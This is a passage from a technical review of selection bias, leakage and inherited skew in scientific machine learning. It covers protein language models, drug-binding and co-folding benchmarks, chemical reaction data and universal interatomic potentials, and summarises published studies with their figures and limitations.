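Most developers train protein language models on UniProt, a public database of protein sequences, or on UniRef, a version that groups similar sequences. Arcadia Science (2024) points out that public protein databases grew without any plan for sampling the diversity of life. According to *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design*, these databases now over-represent humans, pathogens, model organisms (species such as mice that many laboratories study) and proteins that are easy to test. The over-representation of easily tested proteins is also a concern in predicting how drugs bind to proteins.

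In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) counted the clusters in UniRef50, which groups sequences that are at least about 50% identical.

| Group | Clusters in UniRef50 |
|---|---|
| Bacteria | 30.7 million |
| Fungi | 6.3 million |
| Plants | 6.0 million |
| Insects | 2.4 million |
| Archaea | 865,000 |
| Viruses that infect bacteria | 266,000 |
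| Human viruses (18 families) | 114,000 |
| Invertebrate viruses | 6,600 |
| Plant viruses | 3,400 |

The cellular groups in the table outnumber the viral ones by 119 to 1, even though clustering removed many near-duplicates. These counts don't show how much of the imbalance comes from biologists' choices and how much from real differences in diversity.

### Rating species by likelihood

Ding and Steinhardt reported in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* (2024) that the models assign systematically higher likelihoods to proteins from certain species, regardless of the protein. Ding gives a longer account of the work in *Re-examining Metrics for Success in Machine Learning* (2024).

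The study used 7,545 sequences of 203 types of protein from 133 species. It compared orthologs, which are versions of a protein that different species inherited from a common ancestor and that usually do the same job. The fruit fly's version had a higher likelihood than the roundworm's 92% of the time, although there is no biological reason for fruit flies to have fitter proteins in general.

Because each species had only some of the proteins, comparing average likelihoods would have been unfair. Ding and Steinhardt instead used Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players who haven't all played each other. Whenever two species had the same type of protein, the one with the higher likelihood won a "match", gaining points while the other lost them. A difference in ratings corresponds to a chance of winning:

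P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

With the largest ProGen2 model, a species a quarter of the way up the ranking had a rating of 1235 and one three-quarters of the way up had 1745, so the higher-rated species should win about 95% of matches between the two. With the largest ESM2 model, the gap was 220 points, which implies a win rate of nearly 80%. The two models' ratings had a correlation of 0.83, so the models mostly favoured the same species.

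Some types of protein have higher likelihoods than others in every species, so Ding also calculated how much of the remaining variation was explained by species. For the largest ProGen2 model, protein type alone explained 42% of the variation in likelihood, and protein type and species together explained 81%. Species therefore accounted for (0.81 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42), or 67%, of what protein type left unexplained. Among the eight models, this share was between 55% and 69% for the ProGen2 models and between 26% and 32% for the ESM2 models.

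The number of sequences a species had in Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that experts have checked, was a poor guide to its rating. The correlations were only 0.22 for ProGen2 and 0.26 for ESM2. But a model can also learn about a species from its relatives. A little-studied rodent, for example, has proteins much like those of the heavily studied mouse. Ding therefore calculated a weighted count for each species *i*:

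weighted count = sum over all species *j* of *n*ⱼ × exp(−*d*(*i*, *j*)/α)

Here *n*ⱼ is the number of sequences from species *j*, *d*(*i*, *j*) is the time since the two species last shared an ancestor, and α sets how quickly a related species' contribution shrinks as that time increases. The weighted count correlated with the ProGen2 ratings at 0.73 and with the ESM2 ratings at 0.61.

This is good evidence that the models inherited much of their species bias from the databases, but it is a correlation, and Ding didn't test it by retraining a model on rebalanced sequences. The adjustable α also gives the weighted count an advantage over the raw one. A correlation of 0.73 accounts for only about half of the variation in the species' ranks. The weighting wrongly assumes that mutations accumulate at the same rate in every species, so a more accurate weighting might explain more.

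Clustering the training data didn't remove the species bias. The ProGen2 developers sampled from clusters of sequences that were 90% identical, and the ESM2 developers sampled first from broader clusters, partly to avoid repeating close relatives. Ding suggests that both kinds of sampling still favour well-studied species because the database gives priority to well-annotated sequences and model organisms when selecting each cluster's representative sequence.

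### Designing proteins by likelihood

Developers train protein language models to give common sequences high likelihoods. This becomes a problem when a protein designer uses likelihood as a measure of fitness.

Suppose a designer uses a protein language model to improve an enzyme from a microbe that lives in hot springs. Most of the enzyme's relatives in the database come from species that live at ordinary temperatures. Where those relatives have a different amino acid, the model may give theirs a higher probability, so switching to it looks like an improvement. Each switch also makes the sequence more like the common relatives, which makes the next switch more likely. The enzyme can lose its heat tolerance along the way, because keeping it does not raise the model's score.

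Ding simulated this process with the largest ProGen2 model. Each run started from a natural protein and made small changes for 10,000 steps, guided by likelihood. The search rejected any sequence whose closest match in a database was no longer a version of the original protein. Across 20 types of protein, the designs drifted towards the versions found in highly rated species, especially when the starting protein came from a low-rated species.

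Many of the lowest-rated species live in extreme conditions. When the starting protein came from a heat-loving microbe, 63% of the designs had a lower predicted melting temperature than the original, and in a third of those cases the drop was more than 20°C. When it came from a salt-loving microbe, 83% of the designs lost some of the unusual acidity that helps such proteins tolerate salt.

Ding predicted all of these properties with software and didn't make the proteins in a laboratory. But many of the finished designs were more than 90% identical to a mammal's version of the protein, and experiments have shown that those versions tolerate heat and salt less well. The direction of the change is therefore believable, though the exact temperatures may not be.

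Whether the design process amplifies the bias depends on how strongly it favours likely sequences. In Ding's method, the chance of ending at a given sequence is proportional to

(likelihood of the sequence)^λ

If a model gives one candidate a probability of 80% and another 20%, a designer using λ = 1 will get the first 80% of the time. With λ = 2 this rises to 94%, since 0.8² is 16 times 0.2². A designer who always keeps the most likely candidate will get the first every time, just as the cooking model always predicted "woman".

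Ding used λ = 1, in effect sampling from the model's own preferences among related proteins. The drift is therefore best understood as the result of designing with a model that inherited bias from its training data. The model's preferences could still be more skewed than that data, but Ding didn't compare how often the designs resembled each species' proteins with how often that species' sequences appeared in training.

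To reduce the drift, Ding trained a small additional model to correct the likelihoods, assuming that every natural version of a protein should score as well as the highest-scoring one. One version reduced the average loss of predicted melting temperature by about a quarter and the average change in acidity by about two-thirds. This supports the view that species bias causes part of the damage. *Evaluating Pretrained Protein Language Model Embeddings as Proxies for Functional Similarity* cites other work in which accounting for evolutionary relationships generally improved predictions of how mutations affect proteins.

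The bias isn't always harmful. Antibodies made in other animals can provoke an immune reaction in people, so a pull towards human sequences might make them safer, although Ding didn't test this.

### Likelihoods that are too low or too high

Gordon and colleagues tested how the likelihood a language model assigns to a protein affects the model's predictions about that protein's mutations. They used 217 datasets from deep mutational scans, experiments in which researchers make many variants of a protein and measure how well each one works. For each dataset, they calculated the likelihood of the original protein and the correlation between the model's ranking of the mutations and the measured ranking.

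Predictions tended to be worst for proteins with very low likelihoods. They improved as likelihood rose, then got worse again when it was very high, especially in the largest models. A designer can therefore treat a very low or very high likelihood for the starting protein as a warning before using a model to decide how to change it.

To find out where the likelihoods come from, Gordon and colleagues used influence functions. These estimate how much a model's output would change if training had given one example slightly more weight, without retraining the model:

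influence of *z* on *f* = −(gradient of *f*) · *H*⁻¹ · (gradient of the training loss on *z*)

Here *f* is the likelihood of the protein of interest and *z* is a training sequence. Each gradient describes how its quantity changes with the model's weights, and *H* describes the curvature of the training loss.

They applied this to four proteins, including the green fluorescent protein that biologists use as a marker. For each protein, a few training sequences had far more influence than the rest, and an ordinary search for related sequences found some of the most influential. In a separate test on ten datasets, they treated mutated copies of a protein as if they were training examples. Copies that were less similar to the original had less influence.

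This fits Ding's finding that close relatives raise a species' rating, and is stronger evidence than a correlation between database counts and ratings because it links likelihood to particular training sequences. But influence functions rely on several approximations, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates can be fragile.

Further training on related sequences can improve or worsen a model's predictions. For each of the 217 datasets, Gordon and colleagues fine-tuned a medium-sized ESM2 model on the 1,000 natural sequences most similar to the original protein. The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and the experimental results.

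| Proteins that received fine-tuning | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.419 |
| All | 0.377 |
| Only those with a log-likelihood below −1.4 | 0.443 |

The extra training generally improved predictions for proteins with low likelihoods but worsened them for those with high likelihoods, and the harm increased as training continued. For proteins below the cut-off of −1.4, the model typically gave the correct amino acid a probability of less than about 25%. Gordon and colleagues chose the cut-off by trying 11 values on the same datasets, so the gain on new proteins could be smaller.

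### Larger models

Hou, Liu and colleagues, in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (2026), help explain why the largest protein models aren't the best at predicting the effects of mutations. In 154 experiments from the same collection, larger models generally gave proteins higher likelihoods, but predictions were best when the typical probability of the correct amino acid was about 30%. An ESM2 model with 650 million parameters did better on average than the 3-billion and 15-billion versions because it put more of the proteins near that level.

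The smallest and largest ESM2 models both did poorly at predicting the effects of mutations in PTEN, a protein whose mutations can contribute to cancer. In experiments, about 20% of the mutations were harmful. The smallest model scored most of them as nearly harmless, and the largest scored most as very harmful. Both models' scores had correlations below 0.3 with the experimental results. A model with 150 million parameters had correlations of 0.55 for cell growth and 0.46 for stability.

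If a model gives the original amino acid at a position a probability of 99.9%, the other 19 share the remaining 0.1%, so every mutation there looks very harmful. The largest model did this at nearly every position in PTEN and could no longer distinguish the positions where mutations matter from those where they don't.

Hou and colleagues found that over-represented species did not cause the poor predictions at high likelihood. Proteins with more relatives in the training data did tend to have higher likelihoods, but a surplus of relatives didn't explain the drop in performance. Some proteins had high likelihoods with few relatives, and increasing the size of the model raised some proteins' likelihoods much more than others', for no clear reason.

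Chance during training also affects the likelihood a model assigns to a protein. Hou and colleagues compared five models with the same design and training data but different random starting points and training order. For one protein, the typical probability of the correct amino acid was about 33% in one model and 10% in another. About a tenth of the proteins had differences of at least 0.5 in log-likelihood. This makes the likelihood of a single protein hard to interpret. Chance is unlikely to explain Ding's species ratings, however, because they combine many proteins and largely agree between two families of models.

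### What models retain about viral proteins

Viral proteins are a useful test of how models handle rare groups. Bigot and colleagues measured perplexity, a score that rises as likelihood falls. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely amino acids. The median perplexity of a medium-sized model from the ESMC family, a successor to ESM2, was 3.2 for cellular proteins and 15.3 for viral ones.

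The imbalance in the training data may not be the only reason for the perplexity gap between viral and cellular proteins. Viruses evolve under unusual pressures, such as having to fit their genes into very small genomes. Bigot and colleagues tested the model on 1,723 cellular proteins that entered the database after its release, so it couldn't have trained on them. Their median perplexity was 5.3, much closer to that of older cellular proteins than to that of viral ones. The researchers conclude that exposure to the training data doesn't fully explain the gap.

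That conclusion holds for exposure to the exact sequences. But the new cellular proteins probably had many relatives in the training data, and Gordon and colleagues' results suggest that relatives strongly affect likelihood. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if viruses and cells had supplied equal numbers of sequences.

Larger models narrowed the gap unevenly. The share of human viral proteins with a perplexity below 5 rose from about 5% in an ESMC model with 300 million parameters to about 17% in one with 6 billion. Retroviruses and papillomaviruses improved most, while the family that includes influenza barely improved. Retroviral proteins have relatives in the genomes of ordinary cells, so a model can learn about them even from cellular data. Hou and colleagues add that larger models can help with viral proteins because the likelihoods assigned to these proteins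 are still below the level that works best for predicting mutations.

A model can still hold information about a group of proteins to which it assigns low likelihood. Bigot and colleagues trained linear probes on models' embeddings to separate human viral proteins from cellular ones, and kept similar sequences from appearing in both the training and test sets. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of cellular proteins, the probe on the largest ESMC model caught 96.7% of the viral ones, compared with 39.2% for perplexity alone. Probes could also recognise viral families missing from their own training data.

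A developer may therefore be able to build a good classifier for a rare group from embeddings, even if the model's likelihoods for that group are unreliable. But as with race in chest X-rays, a probe shows only what information an embedding contains. The probes also didn't test predicting which mutations would stop a viral protein working, which is much harder than recognising that the protein is viral.

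### Common groups and better predictions

In *CoPeP*, Patil, Malviya and colleagues (2026) found that a protein language model didn't consistently predict more common groups better than rarer ones, especially in narrower categories of species. This seems to conflict with the idea that models do better on common groups. They trained the 120-million-parameter model on yearly versions of UniRef from 2015 to 2024 and tested it on 10,000 experimentally confirmed proteins.

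However, "common" here appears to mean common in the test set, which consists mainly of proteins from eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi), including many from humans and mice. Bacteria were rare in the test set, but the model predicted bacterial proteins much better than eukaryotic ones. Bacteria also make up about two-thirds of the cellular clusters in the UniRef50 table above, so the result may support a link between training data and accuracy. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a model will do best on the most heavily studied species.

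Another result from Patil and colleagues shows how a skewed test set can hide a problem. One of their training methods gave extra weight to sequences that had stayed in the database for many years. These sequences come disproportionately from well-studied species, as does the test set, and the method had the lowest perplexity on that set of any they tried. However, it did noticeably worse than the other continual training methods at predicting the effects of mutations, which a developer who measured only perplexity would have missed.

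### Ancestry in human genomic models

Human genetic data has a similar imbalance between populations. Most participants in large genetic studies have been of European ancestry. Polygenic scores estimate a person's risk of a disease by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. These scores are generally less accurate for people of non-European ancestry, particularly African ancestry.

One reason is that the variants in a score often don't cause the disease. They lie close to a variant that does, and people usually inherit the two together. How reliably this happens differs between populations, so a good marker in one may be a poor marker in another. This is a spurious correlation that fails under distribution shift, and more data from the under-represented populations can help correct it.

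The evidence on polygenic scores doesn't automatically apply to DNA language models, which learn to predict missing or upcoming DNA letters rather than estimate disease risk from patients' records. Ding's results for species don't automatically apply either, because any two people's genomes are about 99.9% identical, while the same protein in two distant species can differ at more than half of its positions. To show that ancestry imbalance biases a DNA model, researchers would have to vary the mix of ancestries in its training data and test each version on the same people.

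Even then, lower accuracy for one ancestry group would be only a performance gap. To demonstrate amplification, researchers would also have to show that the model exaggerates a difference between groups in its data. For instance, it might predict a disease in 14% of one group and 6% of another when the shares in the data are 12% and 8%.

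## Selection bias in chemical reaction and drug-binding data

Chemists skew their records through the ingredients they pick, the conditions they try and the results they publish, just as biologists skew protein databases through the species they choose. A model trained on chemists' records can inherit this selection bias.

Chemistry datasets also often have leakage, which means that the test set contains training examples or close copies of them. Leakage makes a model look better than it is, but it doesn't imply that the model's outputs are skewed, let alone more skewed than the training data, which is what amplification requires.

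### Chemists' favourite ingredients

Chemists can grow some metal oxide crystals around organic molecules called amines, and the choice of amine can affect which crystal forms. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) counted the amines in 5,010 published crystal structures. Of the 415 amines, the 70 most popular (17%) appeared in 79% of the structures.

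To test whether the popular amines worked better, Jia and colleagues chose 27 of them and 28 amines that chemists had rarely or never used. Major suppliers sold all 55, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in price. For each amine, they randomly generated about ten combinations of acidity and quantity, centred on the values chemists normally use. Students then ran the 548 reactions without knowing which amines were popular.

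Seventeen of the popular amines (63%) and 21 of the others (75%) produced a good crystal in at least one reaction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Popularity therefore did not predict success, at least for vanadium borates, the only family of crystals the students made.

Chemists were just as conservative about reaction conditions. In three years of laboratory notebooks recording 557 reactions, students worked almost exclusively at pH 8, but the random reactions succeeded over a wide range of pH.

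Jia and colleagues then trained one group of classifiers on reactions that chemists had chosen and another on random reactions. Both training sets included failed reactions and used the same 37 amines, so they differed mainly in reaction conditions. The researchers compared the best classifier from each group on 110 new reactions with 11 other amines.

| | Trained on chemists' choices | Trained on random reactions |
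|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 79% |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Share of successful reactions it predicted | 46% | 85% |

Only 41 of the test reactions succeeded, so a model that always predicted failure would have been 63% accurate. The model trained on chemists' choices did little better. The two models disagreed about 23 reactions. The model trained on chemists' choices predicted that all 23 would fail, but 16 succeeded.

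The comparison somewhat favours the random data, because the test conditions were random too. The gap might have been smaller on reactions that chemists would normally try. In a follow-up, the researchers ran 100 more reactions, each predicted to succeed by only one of the models. For two amines, each model predicted successes that the other did not, and the one trained on chemists' choices was right slightly more often (16 times out of 20, against 12). For six other amines, only the model trained on random reactions made such predictions. Many of those reactions failed, but at least one worked for each amine, which is useful to a laboratory looking for new materials.

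This is good evidence of selection bias and of a model inheriting it, since changing how people chose the conditions changed the model's predictions. It doesn't show what the uneven choice of amines does to a model, because both training sets had the same amines. The researchers didn't test for amplification.

Jia and colleagues recommend that chemists list the possible experiments, exclude any that are impossible, unsafe or too expensive, and choose randomly from the rest. This also produces a record of failures, which journals seldom publish.

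### How a model can predict binding without the protein

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Chemists call the small molecule a ligand and the strength of its grip its binding affinity, which they often give on a logarithmic scale:

p*K* = −log₁₀ *K*

Here *K* is roughly the concentration at which the ligand fills half of the pockets. An increase of one in p*K* means the ligand binds ten times more strongly.

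According to the review *Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning*, published binding affinities tend to come from projects that found strong binders, so a model trained on them may do badly on weak binders.

Developers usually give a model the structures of both the protein and the ligand, hoping it will learn how the two fit together. But chemists who find a molecule that binds tend to make many close variants of it. If most of the known binders for a protein share a chemical core, a model can predict "binds" whenever the core is present and ignore the protein. It will score well on further variants and fail on a new kind of molecule. Researchers can check whether the model uses the protein by removing it from the input and seeing if the score changes much.

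### Hidden cues in DUD-E

Chen, Cruz and colleagues ran this check on DUD-E, a popular benchmark for drug discovery, in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance* (2019). DUD-E covers 102 proteins and contains 22,886 molecules known to bind to them, plus more than a million decoys, molecules that its creators presumed don't bind. To reduce the chance of including a decoy that does bind, the creators compared the candidate decoys with each known binder and discarded the 75% with the most similar structures. This made the remaining decoys easy to recognise from their structure alone.

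Chen and colleagues trained a separate neural network for each protein, using half of its known binders for training and the other half for testing. The average AUROC was 0.98, and it was the same when they replaced the protein with a single dummy atom and retrained the networks. When they trained with the protein and removed it only for the test, AUROC changed by an average of 0.0006. For many proteins, a network could recognise binders well after training on five binders and five decoys.

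To find out which cues the networks used, the researchers took the versions trained without a protein and tested each one on the molecules for all 102 proteins. They then repeated the test using known binders of other proteins as decoys. These are real drug-like molecules, so they don't share the peculiarities of the original decoys. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Network tested on molecules for | Original decoys | Binders of other proteins as decoys |
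|---|---|---|
| The protein it was trained for | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| A protein with a similar function | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| A protein with a different function | 0.62 | 0.50 |

A network can score 0.93 by relying on the resemblance between one protein's binders. That resemblance is mostly absent for proteins with a different function, where the networks did better than chance only with the original decoys. Without either the resemblance or the original decoys, they scored 0.50, as expected of a model with no information about the protein.

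Chen and colleagues also trained a network on ten proteins together, with the protein structures included, and tested it on the other 92. Its AUROC was 0.80, the same as for a version without the structures, and fell to about chance with the new decoys. Even with several proteins and their structures to learn from, the network learned to recognise decoys instead of how molecules bind.

The people who built the dataset introduced selection bias through their choice of decoys. This bias created a spurious correlation between a molecule's structure and the label "doesn't bind", which the networks learned. Chemists' choices also made the binders resemble one another, which led to leakage when a random split put close variants of a molecule in both the training and test sets.

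### Overlap between PDBbind and its usual test

Many newer models learn from PDBbind, a database of about 19,400 measured structures of protein-ligand complexes, each with its binding affinity. Developers usually test these models on CASF-2016, a set of 285 such complexes. They remove the test complexes from the training data, but close copies can remain. Li, Guan and colleagues (2023) reorganised the database to address this problem in *Leak Proof PDBBind*.

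Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, looked for the copies by comparing three-dimensional structures. Proteins with quite different sequences can have nearly identical pockets, which a comparison of sequences could miss. They treated a training complex as a copy of a test complex if it met all three of these conditions:

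- protein similarity > 0.8
- ligand similarity + (1 − distance between the ligands' positions) > 0.8
- difference in p*K* of no more than 1

Both similarity scores range from 0 to 1, and the distance is in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). By this standard, 49% of the test complexes had a close copy in the training data.

The researchers removed 711 training complexes that were too similar to a test complex or had virtually the same ligand with a similar affinity. They removed another 1,451 that nearly duplicated other training complexes, and named the result PDBbind CleanSplit. They then trained several models on the original and filtered versions. The table gives the error on CASF-2016 in p*K* units. GEMS is the researchers' own model. The look-up method uses no machine learning and averages the affinities of the five most similar training complexes.

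| Method | Error with original data | Error with CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up | 1.52 | 1.65 |
| Pafnucy | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| GEMS | 1.22 | 1.31 |

Pafnucy, a well-known model from 2018, lost the most accuracy. Its typical error grew from a factor of about 11 to about 30. GenScore, a more recent model, lost much less and ended with an error of 1.36. Graber and colleagues wanted to retrain other leading models, but most lacked public code, training instructions or data.

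A model might also lose accuracy because it has less data to learn from. Better evidence for leakage comes from the 144 test complexes that had no close copy in the original training data. On these, GEMS had an error of 1.48 when trained on the original data and 1.37 when trained on CleanSplit. GEMS therefore predicted new cases better after training on the smaller dataset, even though it scored worse on the full test.

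Graber and colleagues also removed the protein from GEMS's input. The error was then 1.42 with the original data, lower than that of several published models that used the protein, and 1.57 with CleanSplit. Removing the protein raised the error by about 0.26 with CleanSplit and about 0.20 with the original data, so GEMS used the protein only slightly more than before. This is too small a change to support the researchers' conclusion that GEMS now relies on a genuine understanding of how proteins and ligands interact. They also redesigned GEMS after an early version did badly on this benchmark, so its final score may slightly overstate its accuracy.

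### Predicting the protein and the drug together

AlphaFold 3 and similar "co-folding" models use a protein's sequence and a ligand's chemical structure to predict the shape of the two bound together. The ligand's position in the protein's pocket is called its pose. A predicted pose is commonly counted as correct if it is within 2 ångströms of the measured one.

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four co-folding models on Runs N' Poses, a set of 2,600 structures that scientists released after the models' training data ended. They scored each structure by its resemblance to the closest training example:

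similarity = (share of the pocket in common) × (overlap between the ligands' shapes and chemical features)

All four models did worse as similarity fell. IPT's *Co-Folding Models*, an article in the trade press, reports a success rate of about 20% for the most novel poses.

Škrinjar and colleagues tested a conventional docking program, which uses approximate physics to search for a good fit. When given the protein's correct shape, the program did about equally well at every level of similarity. This suggests that the co-folding models struggle with unfamiliar complexes because of their training, rather than because those complexes are harder to predict. The test isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, since a laboratory wouldn't normally know the protein's correct shape in advance. Another simple method copied the ligand's pose from the closest training example, and for familiar complexes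 it did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 on the 2-ångström standard.

More data of the same kind didn't solve the problem. Boltz-2 trained on more than 25,000 additional database entries, so more of the test structures resembled its training data, but it was no better than its predecessor on those that didn't. The models did better on ligands that appear in many different proteins, such as the building blocks of DNA. Drug-like molecules rarely do, because scientists tend to study each one in only a few proteins.

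These results show a performance gap that follows selection bias in the database. Škrinjar and colleagues also found evidence that the training data overlaps with PoseBusters, an older test that developers often use to report accuracy. About 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters had a similarity to training structures above 50 out of 100. The models hadn't trained on those exact structures, but a high score on PoseBusters is weak evidence that a model will be accurate on structures unlike its training data.

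Newer models have higher overall scores. *Pearl* (2025) reports a success rate of 85.2% on Runs N' Poses, compared with 74.4% for AlphaFold 3. However, Walters points out in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For* that every method in the technical reports for Pearl and another new model still performed poorly on complexes unlike its training data.

### New ligands in a familiar pocket

The largest test on a single protein seems to contradict this. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with unpublished structures of 489 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 predicted about 70% of the poses correctly, Boltz-2 53% and a docking program 40%. AlphaFold 3's accuracy had no meaningful link to how closely a ligand resembled the nearest one in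 its training data.

But up to 326 structures of Mac1 with other ligands were public before the models' training data ended, and the new ligands all bound in the same place, often through the same few contacts. A chemically new molecule can therefore bind in a pose much like known ones, which Škrinjar and colleagues' measure would count as similar. AlphaFold 3 was much worse at predicting unusual shapes of the protein itself. It predicted 4 of 19 cases in which part of the backbone was twisted and none of 20 in which a loop had swung open, although it generally still placed the ligands correctly.

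Two other studies fit this explanation. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests predictions of binding strength and found that accuracy depended on the familiarity of the protein family, not of the ligand. *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* describes a blind challenge on another coronavirus protein, in which several co-folding entries predicted more than 80% of the poses correctly. A baseline that fitted each molecule to the poses of known ligands, without using the protein, reached about 70%.

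A drug developer may therefore find a co-folding model reliable for new molecules that target a well-studied protein but unreliable for a new protein, even if neither set of structures was in the model's training data.

### Physically altered binding sites

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four co-folding models on proteins whose pockets they had altered so that the ligand should no longer fit. They started with CDK2, a protein that binds the cell's energy carrier, ATP, and changed the 11 amino acids that touch it in three ways:

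- They replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP.
- They replaced all 11 with phenylalanine, a bulky, oily one that fills the pocket.
- They replaced each with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

All four models left ATP in place in the glycine version of the protein, but in physics simulations ATP also stayed bound to that version 42% of the time, compared with 61% for the natural protein. The other two changes are better tests because ATP never stayed bound in simulations of them. The models shifted ATP somewhat in several cases but still kept it in or near its usual pocket, sometimes with overlapping atoms.

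Masters and colleagues then altered all 285 complexes in CASF-2016 and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. In more than half of the cases the model had predicted correctly, the ligand stayed in the same pose after each kind of change. High confidence scores did little to rule out this error. Among predictions with a score above 80, 78% were correct for the natural proteins, and 42% to 52% still had that pose after the pocket had changed.

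The researchers suggest that co-folding models keep predicting the old pose because their input includes an alignment of related proteins. Changing a few amino acids in the pocket probably doesn't change the alignment, so the model receives much the same evidence for the old pose. In that case, the family resemblance is a spurious correlation that predicts the pose well for natural proteins but fails for altered ones.

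This experiment does not demonstrate selection bias or leakage. Masters and colleagues found no correlation between how many training examples a protein had and how the model responded to the changes, so over-representation of particular proteins doesn't appear to explain the results.

### What a test of amplification would need

A co-folding model that tends to predict familiar poses may only be reproducing the skew in its training data. To find out whether it amplifies that skew, researchers would have to compare how often it predicts a common pose with how often that pose occurs among similar complexes in the training data. None of the drug-binding studies above made this comparison.

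*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) comes closer to measuring amplification by mapping the range of poses a model can produce for the same complex. It examined three complexes released after the model's training data ended. In one, the model strongly favoured a pose that resembled its training data and only rarely produced one that resembled it less. But the ligand's measured pose resembled the training data about as closely as the favoured one, so the preference didn't cause an error. Measuring amplification would take many more complexes, including enough whose true poses are unlike the training data.

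## Materials models that underestimate the forces between atoms

Materials databases also have selection bias. They cover most of the chemical elements but mainly record atoms at or near their resting positions. Models trained on them tend to make a systematic error, underestimating how strongly atoms resist being moved.

### How a model learns forces

An interatomic potential is a program that takes the positions and elements of a group of atoms and calculates their energy. It adds up a contribution from each atom, which depends on the neighbours within a few ångströms, and gets the forces from the way the total changes as atoms move:

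energy = sum of the contributions *E*ᵢ from every atom *i*

force on atom *i* = −(change in energy per unit of movement of atom *i*)

The energies form a landscape in which atoms rest in the valleys and the steepness of a slope gives the force. An atom that moves from one site to another has to cross a ridge, called a barrier. Researchers use these forces to simulate how a crystal vibrates, melts or carries ions through a battery.

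Energies usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. Yu, Giantomassi and colleagues explain in *Systematic assessment of various universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2024) that the computation DFT requires grows with the cube of the system's size. Doubling the number of atoms therefore takes about eight times as much computation. Machine-learned potentials imitate DFT with a small fraction of the computation. A universal potential covers most of the periodic table, so users don't have to train a new model for each material.

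The first widely used universal potentials, such as M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, were trained on data from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT calculations. The data are snapshots from relaxations, in which DFT software starts from a guess at a crystal's stable structure and moves the atoms to lower their energy until the forces on them almost vanish. CHGNet and MACE-MP-0 used a collection called MPtrj, which has 1.58 million snapshots. Most of the snapshots are close to an energy minimum, and few show surfaces, missing atoms or atoms halfway between two sites.

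### Energies and forces that are too low

In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) compared these three potentials with DFT on kinds of structure missing from the training data.

| Test | Cases | Result for the three potentials |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of a surface | 147 surfaces | Almost always too low |
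| Energy of a missing, extra or misplaced atom | About 130 defects | Mostly too low |
| Highest vibration frequency | 229 materials | Too low in more than 90% |
| Barrier to a moving magnesium ion | About 470 paths | Mostly too low |
| Forces in a hot crystal | 1,000 compounds | Too weak in more than 90% |

The average error in the magnesium barriers was 0.30 electronvolts (eV) for MACE-MP-0, 0.39 for CHGNet and 0.49 for M3GNet. These are large errors, because the rate at which ions cross a barrier falls exponentially with its height. At room temperature, a model that underestimates a barrier by 0.3 eV predicts that ions cross it about 100,000 times too often.

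For the last test, Deng and colleagues simulated each compound at 1,000 kelvin, plotted the model's forces against DFT's and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 means the forces are right on average, and a slope of 0.86 means they are typically 14% too weak. If the errors had been random, about half of the compounds would have had slopes above 1. They call the pattern systematic softening, because the model's energy landscape is less steep than the real one.

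### Why data from near the resting position allows the error

A bond between two atoms behaves roughly like a spring. If *k* is its stiffness, *x* is how far it has stretched and *m* is the moving mass, then

force = −*kx*

energy = ½*kx*²

frequency = (1/2π)√(*k*/*m*)

If a model learns a stiffness that is 80% of the true value, its forces and energies are 20% too low, but its vibrational frequency is only about 11% too low. This is because frequency scales with the square root of stiffness, and √0.8 is about 0.894.

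Suppose the bond's true stiffness is 10 eV per square ångström and the model has learned 8. When the bond is stretched by 0.01 Å, the true force is 0.1 eV/Å and the model predicts 0.08. The difference of 0.02 adds very little to the average error that training minimizes. At 0.3 Å the difference is 0.6, thirty times as large, but a dataset of relaxations contains few bonds stretched that far, so the model can have a low training error even with the wrong stiffness.

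This explains how the stiffness can be wrong, but not why it is nearly always too low. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the models training mostly on small forces and energies, which leads them to predict values that are too small elsewhere. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining a model on different data. Model size may also matter. MACE-MP-0 has about 11 times as many parameters as CHGNet and softened less, although both trained on MPtrj.

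Models inherit this softening from a skew in which arrangements of atoms the training database contains. The forces in the data aren't too weak by the standard of DFT, so the labels contain no softness for a model to amplify.

### Correcting the forces with one number

If a model's forces were all too weak by the same proportion, multiplying its energies by a constant would fix them. Deng and colleagues tried this with CHGNet on a lithium compound, using one structure from a DFT simulation to set the constant. The slope rose from 0.859 to 0.965, so most of the softening disappeared.

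However, the average force error fell only from 0.190 to 0.166 eV/Å, so uniform softening was a small part of the model's total error on this compound. Adjusting all the model's weights with ten structures cut the error further, to 0.125 eV/Å. Both tests used the same compound for tuning and testing, so they don't show that one structure can correct a universal potential for every material. The abstract of the published version, *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, no longer mentions correction with a single data point and says only that a considerable part of the error can be corrected efficiently.

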